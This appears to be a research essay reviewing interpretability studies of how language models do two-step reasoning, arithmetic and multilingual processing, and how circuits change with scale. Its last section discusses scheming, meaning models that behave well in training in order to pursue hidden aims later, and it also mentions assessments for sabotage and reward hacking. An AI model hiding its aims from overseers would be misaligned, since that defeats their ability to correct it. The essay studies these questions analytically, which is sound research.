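Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, compared 19 models across several generations, from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models did better with written steps than without, but the gap seemed to shrink as models grew. This trend is hard to interpret because the dataset does not exclude questions whose subject and answer appear together in text. Larger models memorize more of their training text, so their gains could come from better composition or from recalling text that already links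 the subject to the answer.

The comparison also leaves out reasoning models, because their written steps can't always be switched off, and its newest models date from early 2025. It therefore doesn't measure how well later models answer in a single pass.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 54% of a set of two-step questions about real facts without writing steps. Its 2025 successor, Qwen3 8B, answered 52%, and Llama 3 8B answered 51%. These results give no sign that newer models of similar size are better at combining facts, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and the questions also allow shortcuts.

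### Facts that no model has seen

Balesni and colleagues used made-up facts to rule out shortcuts completely. Their paper first appeared under the title "The Two-Hop Curse". They gave the revised version a more cautious title because some of its new experiments succeeded.

The main experiment used 693 made-up chains of facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the single facts, each phrased in 30 ways. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-step question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written steps, to encourage the models to learn a general method. The other 243 chains were used for testing.

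The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They did well on the new two-step questions when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they could not. Without written steps, Llama and Qwen gave the right answers about the same probability as randomly shuffled answers, so they showed no sign of preferring the right ones.

One possible explanation is that the models had stored the facts in the wrong order. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10 but only works out that Russ is married to Hay in layer 20, it can no longer look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues doubted this could fully explain the result, because a random arrangement would put the facts in the right order half the time, giving about 50% accuracy. To test it, they trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed near chance.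 Adding a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10 didn't help either, because what the model learned about the training chains did not carry over to new ones.

The models did answer some questions when the two facts had appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as latent reasoning, but they explain that seeing Russ and Showing in one document lets the model link them directly, which is the first shortcut in the November study. Accuracy dropped when facts about three other chains separated the two facts, and fell to chance with ten.

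The more persuasive success came from combining invented facts with real ones. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned from ordinary text that Martin Odersky created Scala, but Nadia is invented, so no text connects her with him. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time, and it answered the two-step question correctly about 20% of the time. If it answered correctly only when it knew the real fact, it combined the two facts in about 30% of those cases.

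The same model can combine two facts but usually doesn't, and it cannot when both facts are new. A general procedure for chaining lookups should work regardless of where the facts came from.

A model can fail at a two-step question even when both facts are in the prompt and it doesn't have to recall them. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains irrelevant premises. They trained a three-layer transformer on an artificial version of the task, and it too guessed among the premises for a long time before its accuracy jumped to 100%. This shows that a small network can learn to do the two steps exactly, given enough examples of that one task.

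### A bridge that arrives too late

Several of these failures could occur because the model works out the bridge at the wrong depth. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examined when six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters work out the bridge, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

The researchers read the model's activity with Patchscopes, which uses the model to describe its own vectors. They copy a vector from one run into a second run, where the prompt gives examples of names followed by descriptions. If the model then writes "John Lennon", they conclude that the vector encoded him. This can detect a bridge in early layers where the logit lens finds nothing. It may also place the bridge in too early a layer, because the second run's layers could finish a lookup that the first run had only begun.

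At the position where "Imagine" ends, the method found John Lennon, or the equivalent intermediate answer in other questions, in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. At the end of the whole question, the final answer appeared in later layers, which is the order a two-step procedure would produce. Blocking attention between the two positions in the middle layers often changed the output, so information has to pass from one to the other.

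Biran and colleagues then compared questions a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong although it could recall both facts. These are the averages for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

| First layer at which the stage appears | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge readable at the end of its description | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information passes to the end of the question | 10.2 | 7.5 |
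| Answer readable at the end of the question | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the answer is wrong, the information seems to leave before the bridge appears. That would explain the failure, but part of the pattern comes from how it was measured. For right answers, the researchers looked for the point at which blocking attention made the answer wrong. For wrong answers, they counted any change in the text, a looser test that could be met at earlier layers. Also, the bridge appeared later for wrong answers than for right ones in only four of the six models.

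A second experiment tested the idea by giving the model extra layers of computation. Back-patching runs the question once, takes the vector at one position from a later layer, and puts it into an earlier layer at the same position in a new run. The computation continues from there, so the bridge passes through the middle of the network twice. For 32 to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. In Llama 3 8B, back-patching corrected 39% of failures when applied at the end of the description and 47% when applied at the end of the question.

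These figures are upper limits on what timing can explain, because success with any one pair of layers was enough. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs and Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers, has 3,160, so some successes will be luck, and the larger model has more chances of a lucky one. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", but they did not check whether the subject and the answer appear together in training text, as "Imagine" and Yoko Ono do in many documents.

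Even so, back-patching fits the basic architecture well. A transformer stores its facts in particular layers, so unlike a person, it can't use a fact at any point in its reasoning during a single pass. To chain any two facts in one pass, it would need a copy of the second fact in a layer after the one where it finds the bridge, which would mean storing much of what it knows twice.

### Composition through grokking

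Small networks can learn to make that second copy. Boshi Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that transformers trained on artificial facts can grok two-step questions, learning to answer them long after fitting the training data. According to Biran and colleagues, the circuit was similar to the one in the larger models, finding the bridge in one place and then using it in another. Balesni and colleagues note that the result depended on the proportion of two-step examples to single facts in the training data, and that the circuit failed on examples outside the training distribution.

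*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) locates that failure in the second hop. Networks composed facts reliably when the second hop resembled what they had trained on, and always failed when it did not. In both cases the lower layers found the bridge correctly. The upper layers had also trained on the second facts needed in the failed cases, but mainly to turn a question into an answer, and did not apply them to the bridge. The paper proposes a training method that lets the network run the same circuitry again on its own intermediate results. This considerably improved performance on the difficult questions, much as back-patching did for Llama.

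A network that learns "singer of Superstition → Stevie Wonder" and "Stevie Wonder → Lula" can use unrelated features for Stevie Wonder as an output and as an input, because nothing in the two tasks forces them to match. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that adding a trivial third task, in which the network has to repeat each bridge entity (here, Stevie Wonder), was enough to make composition work on new combinations in artificial settings.

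Grokked composition is hard to classify as an algorithm or a heuristic. The network follows a short sequence of steps that gives right answers for combinations of facts it has never seen, but only when those facts reached the right layers in the right form. In modular addition, the learned rule applied to every pair of numbers, whereas here only the connection between the two lookups is general, and the lookups themselves are lists of stored facts.

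### Facts that a model can repeat but not use

Balesni and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch in large models. A model trained on "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns to produce the word "Hay", but the second step needs the representation the model forms when it reads that name. Shi tested this by fine-tuning three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a changed fact, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and asking for the head of state of her country of citizenship.

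The fine-tuned models stated the new fact almost perfectly but answered only about 30% of the two-step questions. In a quarter to a half of the wrong answers, they stopped after one hop and gave "Japan" as the name of a head of state. Shi then compared the residual stream vector at the end of "the country she is a citizen of" with the one the model has after reading "This is about Japan". Fine-tuning should have moved the first vector closer to the second, but it did not.

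Shi also replaced the vector with the one for Japan and changed nothing else. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on one form of the questions rose from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55%. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The replacement worked only up to the middle layers, as Biran and colleagues would predict, because by then the second hop has begun without the new vector.

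The missing bridge explains a large part of the failure, but not all of it. The original models knew 86 to 91% of the second facts, so a fully working second hop should have done much better than 55% once it had the right bridge. In Llama 3 8B, the replacement brought accuracy to at most 45%. Shi's conclusion that "the reasoning is intact and the writing is wrong" therefore overstates how well the reasoning works.

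The practical result is more impressive. Shi added a term to the training loss that pulls the vector at the end of the description towards the one for the new country:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_\ell(\text{description}) - h_\ell(\text{new entity}) \rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell(\text{new entity}) \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer $\ell$. Without any two-step questions in the training data, Qwen2.5 7B then correctly answered 71% of the questions about changed facts and 54% of the original questions about real facts. On questions about real facts, a model can use associations between the subject and the answer. For changed facts, those associations lead to the old answer, so they can't explain the 71%.

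However, the method builds the first hop into the phrase that the test question uses. It therefore shows that a model can complete the second hop when the intermediate answer is placed there, but it is weaker evidence about whether models would find that answer by themselves. The method also damaged other knowledge. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 got only 66% of the related facts it had known before right, though ordinary fine-tuning was worse, at 42%.

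### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the clearest example of latent reasoning in a commercial model. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features together raise the score of "Austin".

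The researchers tested each link by suppressing one group of features in the real model:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the general capital features nearly unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals and left Texas nearly unchanged.
- Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model continue with something other than a capital.

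The most direct test replaced the intermediate answer, Texas. The same analysis of a prompt about Oakland gave a matching graph, with features for California in place of those for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still named Dallas, so an association between Dallas and the answer could not have produced this. The second step uses whatever state the first step produces, as a procedure would. The swap also worked for places that are not US states, but the researchers sometimes had to inject the new features more strongly, which suggests that the circuit fits states best.

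The same graph contains a direct connection from the Dallas features to those that promote "Austin", bypassing Texas. You would expect this subject-answer shortcut in a model trained on many documents that mention both cities. Both routes favour "Austin", so their contributions add up.

The second step combines partial clues. The Texas features raise the scores of things related to Texas, the general features raise the scores of capitals, and Austin gets support from both. Pythia reached Italy in much the same way, by combining clues about the Colosseum and about countries. So the computation has two sequential steps, at least one of which is a sum of heuristics, and another heuristic runs in parallel.

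### What two routes do to the question

A model can use both two-step reasoning and a shortcut to produce a single answer, as it does for the Dallas prompt. The California experiment doesn't measure how much each route contributes to the score for "Austin". The researchers chose how strongly to suppress Texas and inject California, so the answer "Sacramento" shows only that the two-step route can override the shortcut when the intervention is strong enough.

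The filtered test of November 2024 shows what models can do where shortcuts are missing, so it doesn't measure how they answer ordinary questions either. A model with a weak two-step route and a strong shortcut would fail the test but still get ordinary questions right. The two-step route is often strong enough to give the answer alone when the bridge is a country, but hardly ever when it is a year. A right answer to an ordinary question about someone's birth year therefore probably depends more on what the training data contained about that person.

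The mixture matters most when the two routes give different answers. If someone edits a model so that it places Dallas in California, the two-step route should now lead to Sacramento, but the direct link from Dallas to Austin remains. The model would then answer Sacramento when it writes out its steps, and quite possibly Austin when it answers at once. Yang and colleagues had pointed out in their first paper that changing single facts will never be enough if a model also stores their consequences separately.

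## What changes as models train longer and grow larger

A larger network has more neurons, so it can hold a larger number of narrow rules, each of which lowers its loss on the inputs that the rule covers. By this argument, patchworks should grow with the model. But larger models usually also train on more text, and with enough varied examples, one shared mechanism may take up less of the network's capacity than a separate rule for every case. A similar pressure produces grokking in small networks. By this second argument, patchworks should merge into shared mechanisms.

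It is easy to mistake one kind of change for another here:

- **Better accuracy.** The model gets more answers right. Its rules may simply have become sharper or more numerous.
- **More sharing of parts.** The model uses the same component on inputs that a smaller model handles separately.
- **A switch to one procedure.** The model starts to produce all its answers by steps that have one short description.

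Models can become more accurate without switching from heuristics to algorithms, as seems to have happened between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They can also come to use the same mechanism in more contexts without such a switch. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses its lookup for 6 plus 9 in tables and citations as well as in sums.

### The same steps, carried out by different heads

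In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four simple tasks through 154 training checkpoints of the Pythia models. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, defining a circuit as the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

They examined one task most closely. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In Pythia 160M, the computation has three steps:

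1. Earlier heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Another set of heads uses this information to direct later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

The heads that did these jobs changed during training. One became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. To test whether the procedure had changed too, the researchers measured how much each step depended on the heads named in their account, as a share of its dependence on all the components that could have influenced it. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed, and were also high in the larger models.

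This is good evidence that a procedure can persist when the components that carry it out change, but only for one task. All four tasks were also easy enough for small models, and most sizes ended training with about the same performance, so a larger model had little to gain from a new method. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show different trends.

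Such tasks are also limited in what they can reveal because models develop the circuits for them early in training. Name-mover heads emerged within the first 2 to 8 billion of 300 billion training tokens, regardless of model size. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that induction circuits formed within the first 0.3 to 2% of training in three models with about a billion parameters each. A mechanism that replaces a patchwork of heuristics late in training would have to be found on harder problems.

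Sun and Toneva reached a similar result for the name task without first describing the procedure the models use. They made variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the procedure unchanged. They then checked whether a second model's activity resembled the first model's as closely as the variants did. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Models in the same family seem to use the same procedure even when their sizes are very different, while similar-sized models from different families may not.

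### Why counting parts is misleading

Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models had larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. They measured circuit size by counting components, and larger models have more components, so a larger circuit doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned more separate rules. On the name task, the circuit grew while the procedure stayed much the same.

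Different circuits can even compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on copying. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model had to predict "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training text, and added a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition in each model, 75 in total.

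The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common ones and used different connections, but models don't seem to have entirely separate mechanisms for rare words. Connections found with one band also improved performance on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within one band also gave different circuits. The search removes connections one at a time, and when several could do the same job, small differences decide which one survives. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits in those models differed in function as well as structure.

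Makou and colleagues did not look for specialization inside a component, so their study can't rule out a patchwork like the number rules in Llama 3, which belong to individual neurons within an MLP layer.

A network's design can matter more than its size. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed attention heads one at a time, starting with those whose removal did the most damage, until a model had lost 80% of its performance.

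| Model | Name task | Repeated random tokens | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | over 20 (no working circuit) | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 (the text gives 8) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The gap between the families is much larger than any trend within them. Venkatesh attributes it to grouped attention in Qwen2.5, where six or seven heads share one set of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts every head that uses it. The families also differ in training data and tokenizer, so the comparison can't show whether grouped attention is the cause. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, removing attention from the first layer destroyed factual recall. This doesn't show that the models recall facts by a single procedure, because such an early layer probably supplies information that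 many different later computations need.

Circuits also seem to become less similar as the difference in model size grows. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses a small model's circuit to predict the circuit in a larger model. The method worked best from the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and less well across larger size differences and in Qwen2.5.

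### A skill that only the largest model had

Small models lack some abilities that larger ones have. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers four-option multiple-choice questions in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). Chinchilla scored 68% when it had to answer with a letter, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about chance. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead. The small models also failed a test that required no knowledge, only giving the letter next to a specified token.

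In the 70-billion-parameter model, 45 of more than 5,000 components accounted for 80% of the direct contribution to the correct letter. One group of attention heads moves information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use that information to attend to the matching label and copy its letter.

This looks like a general procedure for finding the label of the Nth option, so the researchers tested it. They restricted the correct letter heads' comparisons to three dimensions, which did not hurt performance on ordinary questions. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the model itself did poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. Some other components were narrower still, with certain heads mostly attending to one fixed letter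 and most MLP layers strongly promoting just one or two letters.

The larger models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions relies on a partly general sequence of steps, along with some narrow rules. The smaller models couldn't do the task, so there is no earlier mechanism to compare it with. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the task is hard for a network to learn.

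### Features shared across languages

The best evidence that larger models share more parts comes from translation. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For a paragraph and its translation, with active features $F_1$ and $F_2$, they measured intersection over union:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

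For instance, if 300 features are active in the English version, 250 in the French and 110 in both, the overlap is 110/440, or 0.25. Some features may be active in almost any text, so the researchers also calculated the overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. Many more were shared across languages in the middle layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model did. The difference between the two models was especially large for English-Chinese and French-Chinese, pairs with different scripts, where a model can't rely on similar spelling.

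Lindsey and colleagues showed that the model uses the shared features by intervening on them. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in three languages and replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features found using an English prompt. Each time, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question, although the replacement worked only at about four times the features' normal strength.

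Anthropic's summary of this research states that shared circuitry increases with scale, a broad conclusion to draw from a comparison with one smaller model. The measure also depends on the learned features, so part of the gap could come from differences in how well those features describe each model. Size isn't the only influence on sharing. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, a 2025 study that retrained models on different mixtures of languages, found shared representations even when no language dominated the training data.

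A model that shares parts across languages doesn't have to learn "opposite" several times, but the sharing doesn't show how the model gets from "small" to "large". It could be using one lookup table for all three languages. Function-vector heads, which Yin and Steinhardt found to matter more in larger models, leave a similar question open, because they select a task that other components carry out.

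### Longer training and longer rules

Some rules become more specific during training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' predictions with those of n-gram counts, which predict the next word from the few words before it. The study trained 18 models of three architectures and saved 73 checkpoints of each. In every model, across different sizes, predictions overfit longer and longer n-grams as training went on. A model that keeps adding narrower rules would be expected to show this pattern, but the evidence is about outputs, and a model could match the counts for other reasons.

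Work on how arithmetic develops during training is less conclusive. The number rules in Pythia-6.9B accumulated gradually, with no sign that one method replaced another. In another model, *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) found that the correct digit became easier to read from the internal activity during training, and concluded that prediction alone can produce something that functionally resembles a procedure. But a growing set of rules that gave the right answer more often would also make the digit easier to read.

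Learning to combine facts seems to require a great deal of data. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on artificial facts and found that they could learn to chain several lookups without writing out the steps, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the difficulty of the task. This may help explain why larger commercial models scored only slightly better than smaller ones on two-step tasks without written reasoning.

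### Shortcuts that replace a step-by-step procedure

For some tasks, there is a theoretical reason to doubt that more layers will make a network work step by step. Take a procedure with a fixed set of states, such as tracking whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of 1s. Each new state depends on the previous state and the current symbol:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Following this rule literally would take one layer per symbol. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. They proved that there is always a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the length. It combines neighbouring steps in pairs, as the shuffling networks did. For a large class of procedures, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length, although the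 layers may need to be very wide. The exceptions involve certain complicated sets of reorderings, which a fixed depth could handle only if a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

These shortcuts compute exact answers rather than guessing from associations. Transformers also learned good solutions in practice. Liu and colleagues trained networks with up to 16 layers on 100-symbol sequences from 19 procedures, and for each procedure the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences.

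The solutions the networks learned failed on unfamiliar inputs. To tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even, the theoretical shortcut uses attention to count the 1s and an MLP to convert the count into an answer. The MLP has to learn the answer for each count separately. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the count in a sequence of 100 symbols almost never exceeds 75, so the network has no examples with a count of 90. Accuracy did fall when the researchers changed the proportion of 1s, and it fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which apply the same step to every symbol, stayed perfectly accurate on both tests, as did transformers trained to write out each state and attend mostly to recent tokens.

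A larger transformer can handle more counts and longer sequences with the same kind of shortcut. Greater size may therefore only raise the counts and lengths at which it fails, and training does little to push it toward the step-by-step procedure instead.

### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies varies model size while holding everything else fixed and also tests a mechanism on inputs left out of training. Researchers could do both by extending the test suggested for rotation, which withholds whole ranges of sums from pretraining. They would train one architecture at four or five sizes on the same text and save checkpoints throughout. At each size and checkpoint, they would find the neurons that addition depends on and take three measurements.

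| Measurement | If larger models add rules | If larger models consolidate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sums in the withheld ranges | Low at every size | Rises with size until it matches other sums |
| Effect of removing the neurons found on one range of sums | Mostly limited to that range | Increasingly damages all ranges |
| Share of those neurons' activity that one short formula explains | Flat or falling | Rises with size |

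The results could be mixed. If removing neurons increasingly hurt accuracy in every range as models grew, but accuracy on withheld sums stayed low, larger models would be sharing parts across ranges without switching to one procedure.

The researchers would need to repeat each circuit search several times, because a single search can make identical mechanisms look different. They should also compare neurons only on sums that every size gets right, so that a difference in accuracy isn't mistaken for a difference in method. The Pythia models can't be used, because their training text is already fixed. Models with a few hundred million parameters would be affordable but may be too small for a switch to appear. Companies that train a series of smaller models before a large run could leave the same sums out of the training text for all of them, probably at little extra cost.

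## From the models studied to frontier models and arguments about deception

Much of what researchers know about heuristics and algorithms inside networks comes from five models or model families.

| Network | Parameters | Released | Main tasks in the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2021 | Addition, recall of facts, tasks shown by example |
| Othello-GPT | About 25 million | 2022 | Predicting legal moves |
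| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 2023 | Recall of facts, arithmetic, changes during training |
| Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | 2024 | Arithmetic, two-step questions |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | October 2024 | Addition, rhymes, two-step questions |

Research from 2026 often still uses older models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended attribution graphs to Gemma 3, a Google model from 2025. The 2026 arithmetic studies by Feucht and colleagues and by Naganna and colleagues both used Llama models from 2024. Part of the reason is that researchers can patch or silence a component only if they have the model's weights, and the companies that build many of the strongest models keep the weights private.

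The closest thing to a circuit study of a model released in 2026 is Anthropic's work on its own Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs when it assessed the model for problems such as sabotage and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Each graph covers one prompt, so this work is much more limited than what Nikankin and colleagues did for Llama 3.

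Even for the models in the table, the studies cover few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues succeeded on about a quarter of their prompts, and they stress that even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They describe the cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates on some input but not how often. The unexplained three-quarters probably include prompts that rely on mechanisms that work mainly by choosing where to attend.

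This selection probably favours heuristics. A 2024 blog post, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, proposes heuristics as the basic unit for explaining networks, with the caveat that simple rules are easier to recover than complex data structures. Researchers should therefore expect to find more simple rules, regardless of how common each is in networks.

### What one forward pass leaves out

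GPT-J and Pythia learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Companies now also train models with reinforcement learning, which can reward a whole attempt at a task, such as writing a program that passes its tests. During an attempt, a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, run code, read the results and continue, sometimes for hours.

A mechanism found in one forward pass may not describe a computation that spans many passes. If Llama 3 8B writes 5,000 tokens before answering, it runs its 32 layers 5,000 times in sequence, so a chain of dependent steps can pass through as many as 160,000 layers. Writing also helps with two-step questions, many of which models seem to get wrong because they find the intermediate answer in too late a layer to use it for the second step. Once the model writes that answer down, the next pass can read it from the first layer.

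A model that adds small numbers with overlapping rules about size and last digits could still add two 30-digit numbers in writing, one column at a time. The rules would supply each one-digit sum, and the written text would store the carry. The whole computation would be an algorithm, even though each forward pass looked like a bag of heuristics.

The rules would still matter, because their errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time gets 1,000 steps in a row right only 37% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. So single-pass studies may be more useful for finding where a long computation fails than for explaining how it works.

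Researchers have begun to trace written reasoning. An attribution graph explains one next-token prediction, so *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and builds a compact graph for each sentence. In the Gemma 3 study, one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a high-end GPU. At that rate, one GPU would need about 69 days to trace every token of a 5,000-token answer, and someone would then have to interpret the graphs.

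### A shared workspace in newer models

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that newer models reuse some machinery across many tasks (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6.

They looked for directions in the residual stream that dispose a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. To find them, they calculated how a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final residual stream at that position and every later position $t'$, then averaged over 1,000 prompts:

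$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying the model's final matrix by $J_\ell$ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The averaging in $J_\ell$ removes effects that depend on a single context. This method, called the Jacobian lens, avoids the logit lens's assumption that every layer uses the same format.

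Only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but they have a large effect on its reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Swaps like this produced the intended answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

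A control experiment tested whether these directions are special. The researchers represented the unstated middle term by a different method, then split the resulting vector into a part made from the lens directions and a remainder. Swapping only the first part produced the intended answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder, which contained most of the variation, produced it on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading back into the lens directions.

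They then tested whether the model uses the same representation for different tasks. The same swap of France for China changed the model's answers for capital, main language and continent. Across 16 such tasks, swaps gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside this shared space, or the directions for number tokens may not capture how the model represents them.

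The successful swaps are good evidence that a large model passes intermediate results between steps in a common format, which a general procedure needs. If the lookup for capitals reads the country from a shared place, it works with any earlier step that writes a country there. The lookups could still be lists of associations. At normal strength, the swaps failed more often than they worked, so the sharing is partial, or the lens captures only part of it.

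Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on the shared space. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in that space changed the famous author the model named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the model had to continue the passage instead, it carried on in Spanish despite the swap. Removing the ten strongest directions at every position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely changed it on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps store what the model would otherwise hold in the shared space.

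These results suggest that specialized mechanisms handle routine predictions while a small common channel connects steps. The channel may be larger than it looks, because the lens finds only concepts that match a single token. Independent checks are limited so far. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the study from the standpoint of the brain theory that inspired it. The researchers revised their work partly in response to the pair's questions.

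### Does a patchwork leave room for a hidden goal?

A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has aims its developers don't want and behaves well in training because that will help it pursue those aims later. Some people doubt that networks made of heuristics could do this. A schemer needs an aim that persists across situations and a way to connect good behaviour now with that aim later. A collection of narrow rules seems to have no way to store such an aim.

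Belrose and Pope (2024) make a similar argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In their view, an AI learns "a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", and a goal is a description that people apply to the resulting behaviour. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. But they argue from philosophy and from how networks generalize, and they wrote in February 2024, before the reports on the rules in Othello-GPT and Llama 3.

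Belrose and Pope mainly dispute a counting argument from Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher. In this argument, training seems more likely to produce a schemer because many different aims would lead a schemer to behave well in training, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific ones. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that networks can't generalize. Among all the functions that fit 992 examples of four-digit addition, the share that also gets most other sums right is too small for standard software to calculate, yet networks do learn to add.

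One reply under their essay is that a sensible count gives more weight to simple functions, and that such a count does predict generalization. But "pursue whatever aim happens to be there" may also be simple to specify, so simplicity alone doesn't rule out schemers. Circuit studies don't help with this dispute because none measured how likely training is to produce each kind of aim.

The circuit studies do bear on two of Belrose and Pope's briefer claims. One is that deep networks behave like ensembles of shallow networks, which would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. Pythia's recall of facts fits this description, but Leela's look-ahead fits it less well. A model that reasons in writing can also take as many steps as it has room to write.

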